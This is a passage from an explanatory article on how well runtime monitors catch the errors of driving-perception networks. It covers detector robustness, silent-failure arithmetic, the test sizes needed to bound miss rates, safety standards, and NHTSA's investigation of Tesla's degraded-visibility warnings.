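Researchers have since applied similar weighting to other parts of a driving system. *Safety-oriented pedestrian trajectory prediction at urban intersections using time-to-collision and crossing-zone context* (2026) penalises large errors in predicted walking paths. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) gives more weight to surrounding road users when training a network to generate driving videos.

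### Do camera faults affect the detectors too?

Image corruption can disrupt an OOD detector as well as the model it monitors. Even leading detectors have shown weaknesses on driving images with sensor faults, dirty lenses, bad weather and motion blur. Changes to single pixels, such as those that appear as a camera sensor ages, can noticeably alter their performance.

*A Unified Benchmark for Out of Distribution Detection for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared nine detectors on real and simulated driving images with three weather effects and four adversarial attacks. Detectors that measure distances between features did best overall, and those that rebuild the image, as an autoencoder does, were less reliable. The benchmark scores detectors on whether they flag the altered images, so it doesn't show whether they would catch a driving system's errors on those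 images.

A fault can also make a detector's threshold wrong without changing its AUROC. The detector in the earlier example has normally distributed scores, misses 5 percent of errors, and flags 5 percent of correct answers. If dirt on the lens raises every score by one standard deviation, the order of the scores stays the same, but the detector now flags 26 percent of correct answers. If the dirt lowers every score as much, the detector misses 26 percent of errors. A corruption test should therefore keep the threshold fixed, as Vinaykumar and Kamasani did for their networks.

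A network that loses relatively little accuracy in bad conditions can still give misleading confidence scores to monitors that rely on them. Mahin and colleagues measured the average gap between a network's confidence in its detections and the share that were correct. For Faster R-CNN, which kept the largest share of its accuracy in bad conditions, the gap grew from 20 percentage points in clear weather to 28 in rain. For YOLO11m, it stayed below 3 points throughout.

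### Why a better model can make its monitor look worse

If robust training mainly removes errors a monitor would have caught anyway, the monitor will catch a smaller share of those that remain. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 images wrong. Eighty are easy to detect, with a failure AUROC of 0.98, and 20 are hard, with a failure AUROC of 0.60. If the scores are again normally distributed and the monitor may reject 5 percent of correct answers, it catches about 90 percent of the easy errors and 10 percent of the hard ones. The table compares this model with two retrained versions.

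| | Original | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy errors | 80 | 10 | 30 |
| Hard errors | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Accuracy | 90% | 97% | 93% |
| Failure AUROC | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Share of errors caught | 74% | 37% | 44% |
| Silent failures | 26 | 19 | 39 |

Version A has the worst failure AUROC and the fewest silent failures. Version B is more accurate than the original and has a better failure AUROC than version A, but it has the most silent failures, because training replaced some easy errors with hard ones. Accuracy alone would not reveal this problem, and ranking by failure AUROC alone would put the original first. AUGRC combines the two measures and is a better guide, but counting silent failures at the planned threshold is more direct.

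Some metrics give higher scores to worse classifiers. Jaeger and colleagues note that a monitor's average precision at finding errors is typically highest early in training, when the classifier still makes many errors.

An engineer can't assume that a more accurate model's errors will be either harder or easier to detect. *Which models are innately best at uncertainty estimation?* (2022) found almost no correlation (0.03) between accuracy and failure AUROC across 484 models, and the model with the best failure AUROC was the fourth most accurate. In Averly and Chao's tests, better classifiers generally left errors that were easier to detect.

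A fair comparison runs each model with its own monitor on the same scenes, at the same false-alarm rate, and weights the failures each monitor misses by how dangerous they are. *DRIVE-C* (2026), a collection of real driving clips with matching degraded copies, would suit this comparison because an experimenter can see which errors appear only in the degraded copies and whether the monitor catches them.

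## How much evidence would show that a monitor is good enough to rely on?

To show with 95 percent confidence that a monitor misses fewer than 1 percent of a model's errors, engineers need to test it on about 300 independent errors, and it has to catch them all. Even this result would leave most systems with failure rates far higher than people accept from cars and aircraft. The test errors must also resemble the ones the model will make in use, and ensuring this is harder than collecting 300 errors.

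### Failing on the same inputs

The rate of silent failures is the product of two shares:

silent-failure rate = e × m

Here e is the share of inputs the model gets wrong, and m is the share of those errors that the monitor accepts. The formula is exact only if m is measured on the errors this model makes in use. An engineer might instead measure m by inserting artificial errors at random moments of a drive, then multiply it by an error rate from another test. The result can be badly wrong, because conditions that cause the model to make errors may also cause the monitor to miss them.

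Suppose a tenth of a car's images contain sun glare, which affects both:

| | Images | Model errors | Share the monitor misses | Silent failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view | 9,000 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| Glare | 1,000 | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| All | 10,000 | 290 | 38% | 109 |

Nine out of ten artificial errors would fall in clear images, so the monitor would miss only 14 percent of them. Multiplying 290 errors by 14 percent predicts 41 silent failures, but there are 109. The difference is the covariance between the two rates across conditions:

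silent-failure rate = (average error rate) × (average miss rate) + covariance

The covariance is positive when the monitor tends to be worst where the model is worst. In this example it adds 68 silent failures per 10,000 images.

The runway tests by Dario and colleagues showed both possibilities. Heavy noise made both the network and the internal-feature monitor worse. But the image-statistics monitor caught nearly every error in the same noise, so multiplying separate averages would overstate the danger for that monitor.

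Popov and Strigini studied this problem in *Assessing Asymmetric Fault-Tolerant Software* (2010), for software in general, where a primary part does the computation and a secondary part detects its errors. They show that knowing how dependable each part is doesn't tell an engineer how dependable the two are together. The same difficulty arises when several versions of a program run side by side, which engineers tend to regard as more controversial. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini reviewed the side-by-side approach in *Modelling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that it makes software more reliable, but no agreement about how much.

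A very simple monitor can avoid part of this difficulty. Suppose a monitor should raise an alarm whenever an aircraft rolls past a set limit, and engineers judge the chance that its software contains any mistake to be at most 1 percent. If the aircraft exceeds the limit on one flight in 1,000, the chance that a software mistake causes a missed alarm on a given flight is at most 1 in 100,000, even if faulty software would miss every case. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the software contains a mistake doesn't depend on what happens during the flight. Nobody could make the same judgement about a learned detector, because it is certain to miss some errors.

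### Three hundred caught errors

If a monitor's true miss rate is m, the chance that it catches n independent errors in a row is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

m ≈ 3 / n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − m is about −m when m is small. For a bound of 1 percent, the exact number is 299. If the monitor misses any of the errors, the test has to be larger:

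| Errors missed in the test | Errors needed to show a miss rate below 1% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 299 |
| 1 | 473 |
| 2 | 628 |
| 3 | 773 |

A good monitor can easily fail the smallest test. If its true miss rate is 0.5 percent, half the permitted rate, it has only a 22 percent chance of catching all 299 errors. Engineers should therefore decide on a larger test in advance. If they adjust the monitor after seeing which errors it missed, they need new errors for the next test, because they have fitted the monitor to the old ones.

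Small tests leave a monitor's miss rate very uncertain. In the simulated braking trial, the monitor prevented about four of eight accidents, which is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 81 percent.

Collecting the errors takes longer as the model improves. A model that is wrong on one input in 1,000 has to process about 300,000 independent inputs to make 300 errors, and someone has to find them.

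The targets for whole systems are much stricter. *Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (Goldman and Tsotsos, 2024) gives targets of at most 10⁻⁸ failures per hour of driving for a road vehicle and fewer than 10⁻⁹ failures per flight hour for each key component of an aircraft. By the same 3/n rule, showing that a car meets its target takes 300 million hours of driving without a failure.

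Adding a monitor makes the car safer but doesn't shorten this test. Suppose the model makes a dangerous error once every 1,000 hours. To meet the target, the monitor can miss no more than one error in 100,000, and demonstrating that takes 300,000 caught errors. Collecting them takes 300 million hours, the same as without a monitor. A better model can meet the target with a less reliable monitor, which takes fewer errors to test, but the model also makes errors less often, so the test takes just as long.

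Engineers can shorten the test only by producing errors faster, for example by using a simulator or corrupting images. They then have to show that the monitor misses these errors as often as it would miss real ones.

### Why neighbouring video frames don't count separately

Suppose a car's camera records ten frames a second and the network misses a pedestrian for three seconds, making 30 errors on nearly identical images. A monitor that catches one of these errors will probably catch the rest, so the 30 frames provide little more evidence than one. A test with 300 such frames may contain only ten pedestrians. If the monitor catches the errors for all ten, the upper bound on its miss rate is 26 percent. Treating the 300 frames as independent would wrongly give a bound of 1 percent.

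The frames are not always exact repeats. If there are k frames in each encounter, and ρ is the correlation between the monitor's results on two frames from the same encounter, then n frames are worth about as much as

n / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 300 frames in groups of 30, this is 10 if ρ is 1, and about 19 if ρ is 0.5. Even in the second case, the upper bound is about 15 percent.

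Kaul and colleagues followed errors over time and counted each encounter once, which removes the repetition within an encounter. But different encounters can still share a street, a camera or the same afternoon's weather. In Xiong and colleagues' braking test, each system drove 1,000 times through scenes from only 14 streets. An experimenter can estimate the uncertainty more realistically by resampling whole streets or days instead of frames, but if a test has only a few streets, no calculation can show what would happen on others.

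### Can a test set represent the road?

Goldman and Tsotsos argue that in many domains, no set of test images can represent the conditions of use. Ideally, an engineer would measure a model's average accuracy over every image it might receive:

p̄ = (1/N) Σ pᵢ

where N is the number of possible images and pᵢ is the model's accuracy on image i. Goldman and Tsotsos cite an estimate that a camera could capture at least 10⁴⁰⁰ different images of 1,200 by 1,200 pixels. Nobody can test the model on all of them, or list them and draw some at random.

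Dataset builders choose categories, such as rain or night, and collect whatever images they can find in each. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, and it gives reliable estimates only under strong assumptions. For example, the choice of images within each category has to be nearly random, and the builders have to know how common each category is in the real world. A dataset balanced for weather and time of day may still have the wrong mix of road layouts or camera angles.

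Goldman and Tsotsos point to classifiers trained on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which did much worse on new test images collected by the same procedure as the originals. They conclude that larger datasets won't solve the problem and that evaluation should focus on how a model reaches its decisions.

The number of possible images is the weaker part of this argument, because the precision of a random sample depends on its size and hardly at all on the size of the population. That is why the rule of 3/n doesn't include the number of possible images. The stronger part concerns how people choose the images. A million more pictures of dry roads won't reveal errors that occur in low sun on a wet road if nobody collects pictures of those conditions.

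A bound in *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* separates these two problems. It applies to a monitor whose threshold engineers have set using recorded perception faults:

chance of a miss ≤ δ + 1 / (|A| + 1) + TV

Here δ is the target miss rate, and |A| is the number of recorded faults. TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the distribution of recorded faults differs from the distribution of faults in use. It is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two distributions.

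Suppose the engineers aim for 1 percent and have 99 recorded faults. If these follow the same distribution as the faults that occur in use, the bound is 2 percent. If the distance between the two distributions is 0.1, the bound is 12 percent, and a million more recorded faults of the same kind would lower it only to about 11 percent. The engineers can't calculate this distance without knowing what faults will occur in use.

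Goldman and Tsotsos allow for some exceptions, such as a hospital that collects every X-ray it takes in a year. If its X-rays change little from year to year, the collection can serve as a random sample for that hospital. Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) propose something similar for cars in *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*. The population to sample from would be all the data from a fleet with the same sensors over a long period, such as a year.

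The data must also include conditions in which the car is not supposed to drive itself, because the detector has to recognise them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that manufacturers first sell the sensors in a driver-assistance system that owners can use in all reasonable situations, and later upgrade the cars to drive themselves within stated limits.

A fleet's records are a good reply to the claim that random sampling is impossible, because an experimenter can draw moments from them at random. They could also supply the necessary hours, since a million cars driven for an hour a day would cover 300 million hours in 300 days. But someone has to find the failures in them. Drivers may also take over at difficult moments, so the records won't show what the system would have done then. Next year's roads and vehicles may differ from last year's, and customers would be exposed to any failures while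 the manufacturer gathers the evidence.

Goldman and Tsotsos recommend examining how a model reaches its decisions, which can reveal problems that a test set hides. They give the example of a network that recognises ships by the water around them. But examining a model this way doesn't produce a failure rate to compare with a safety target.

### Turning test results into a requirement

Cheng and colleagues also propose requirements that engineers could check by testing. A detector should accept an input only if it falls within the conditions the system was designed for and the model is certain about it. It may then be enough to show that the model's error rate on accepted inputs is below a chosen limit.

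The selective risk is the error rate among the outputs that the monitor accepts. Measuring it tests the model and monitor together, which avoids the mistake of multiplying two separate rates. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 independent accepted outputs without an error.

Cheng and colleagues suggest judging a model's certainty by making small random changes to the image and checking the model's predictions on the altered copies, because the model's own confidence may be too high. They also warn that some limits can't be checked from an image. For example, if a system may drive only in Munich, an ordinary OOD detector probably can't tell whether a photograph shows Munich or another German city.

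One of their requirements counts any output of "uncertain" as correct. This is reasonable only if the fallback action is safe, and it isn't safe for the drone to open its parachute over a road. The requirements also set no minimum for useful operation, so a detector that rejected every input would meet them.

*Outlier Detection as a Safety Measure for Safety Critical Deep Learning* (Henriksson, 2023) addresses the second problem by proposing requirements based on both risk and coverage. The tests on street scenes used one such requirement, with a risk limit of 15 percent. Such a requirement is easy to test and prevents a monitor from passing by rejecting nearly everything.

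The numbers are difficult to choose. A limit of 15 percent doesn't follow from how often the car may injure someone. To derive a limit from that rate, engineers have to convert errors per decision into dangerous failures per hour. For example, a car that makes ten decisions a second and accepts one error in every million decisions accepts an error about every 28 hours. Assuming each error is a separate event, the car meets the target of 10⁻⁸ failures an hour only if no more than one in 3.6 million of these errors is dangerous. The danger measures described earlier could help estimate that share, but nobody has validated them against enough crashes to support such a small number.

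### What standards ask for

Some safety standards give numerical targets. Goldman and Tsotsos list the failure rates permitted at the four safety integrity levels set by the International Electrotechnical Commission. For a part that is needed only occasionally, the targets limit the failures per use. The last column follows from the 3/n rule.

| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures per use | Errors a monitor must catch without a miss |
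|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 | about 30 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | about 300 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

The limits for parts in continuous operation range from 10⁻⁵ failures an hour at level 1 to 10⁻⁸ at level 4. A monitor checks every image but prevents harm only when the model is wrong, so the occasional-use targets fit best if the model rarely makes dangerous errors.

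Car makers also use ISO 26262, a standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. As Henriksson explains, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well someone could control it. They then assign the hazard a level from A to D, with D requiring the most work to reduce risk.

The standard was not written with neural networks in mind. For a hazard at level D, about two-thirds of its techniques for reducing software risk either don't apply to machine learning or need adapting. For example, one technique is to corrupt a variable and check that the program still works. Changing one of a network's millions of weights reveals little about its robustness, and there are too many combinations of weights to test. Henriksson suggests that switching off random parts of the network, as in Monte Carlo dropout, could replace this technique.

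A newer standard, ISO 21448, is meant to reduce the risk of unsafe situations that the designers did not foresee. Henriksson wrote in 2023 that neither this standard nor ISO/PAS 8800, which was then in preparation, explains how to evaluate safety measures for deep learning. An engineer who follows ISO 21448 would therefore still have to decide how many errors a monitor must catch, and in which conditions.

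Aviation regulators faced similar questions. According to Valentin, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency planned in a 2020 roadmap to approve pilot-assistance systems by 2025 and fully autonomous commercial flights by 2035. Its first guidance on machine learning, from 2021, covered how to analyse trustworthiness, assure the quality of training and data, explain the system's decisions and reduce remaining risks.

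Traditional certification examines every path a program can take, which is impractical for a neural network. Valentin concluded in 2022 that it was unclear which methods for checking networks were both practical and strict enough for fields such as aviation.

### Tesla's camera warnings

A US investigation has produced field evidence about a monitor in millions of cars. In October 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety, began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that requires constant supervision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem as FSD failing to react appropriately when visibility is poor.

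In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this as the step that typically comes before a recall. The new opening document, NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), describes the problem more narrowly, as a failure of the monitor that should detect degraded visibility and warn the driver.

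Tesla developed this monitor, which it calls a degradation detection system, when it began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone. NHTSA has counted nine crashes, one of them fatal, and is examining six more that may be related. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash.

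NHTSA found more crashes of this kind in Tesla's responses. In each of them, FSD had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the model and monitor had failed together. Radar could have provided information independent of the cameras, though the documents don't establish that it would have prevented these crashes.

Tesla began developing an update to the monitor in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes had it been installed. NHTSA has concerns about both the original version and the updated one.

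NHTSA can't calculate the monitor's miss rate from these crashes alone. If the monitor warns a driver in time to prevent a crash, there is no crash to report, so the sample consists mainly of the monitor's failures. NHTSA also needs to know how often FSD encountered poor visibility and how often the monitor gave a useful warning. The number of crashes is uncertain too, because limitations in Tesla's data and labeling may have led to under-reporting.

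NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (July 2026) asks Tesla for much of the missing information, including the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms, misses and correct acceptances for both the older and newer versions of the monitor. It requests their thresholds, the sizes of their test sets and the number of examples with fog, glare or airborne dust. Tesla must also provide monthly mileage for each driving mode, which would help relate the reported crashes to how much each mode was used.

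Some of NHTSA's questions are about what happens after the monitor detects a problem. The agency asks how long the system takes to recognise an obscured view and alert the driver, why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and whether efforts to reduce unnecessary braking led to more misses.

Tesla's reply was due on August 12, 2026. As of early December, NHTSA had announced neither a recall nor the end of the investigation.

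The requested counts could show how often each version misses degraded images in Tesla's tests, but not whether its alarms came early enough for the driver to respond. The number of separate drives that produced the test images also matters, since thousands of frames of glare could come from a few sunny afternoons.
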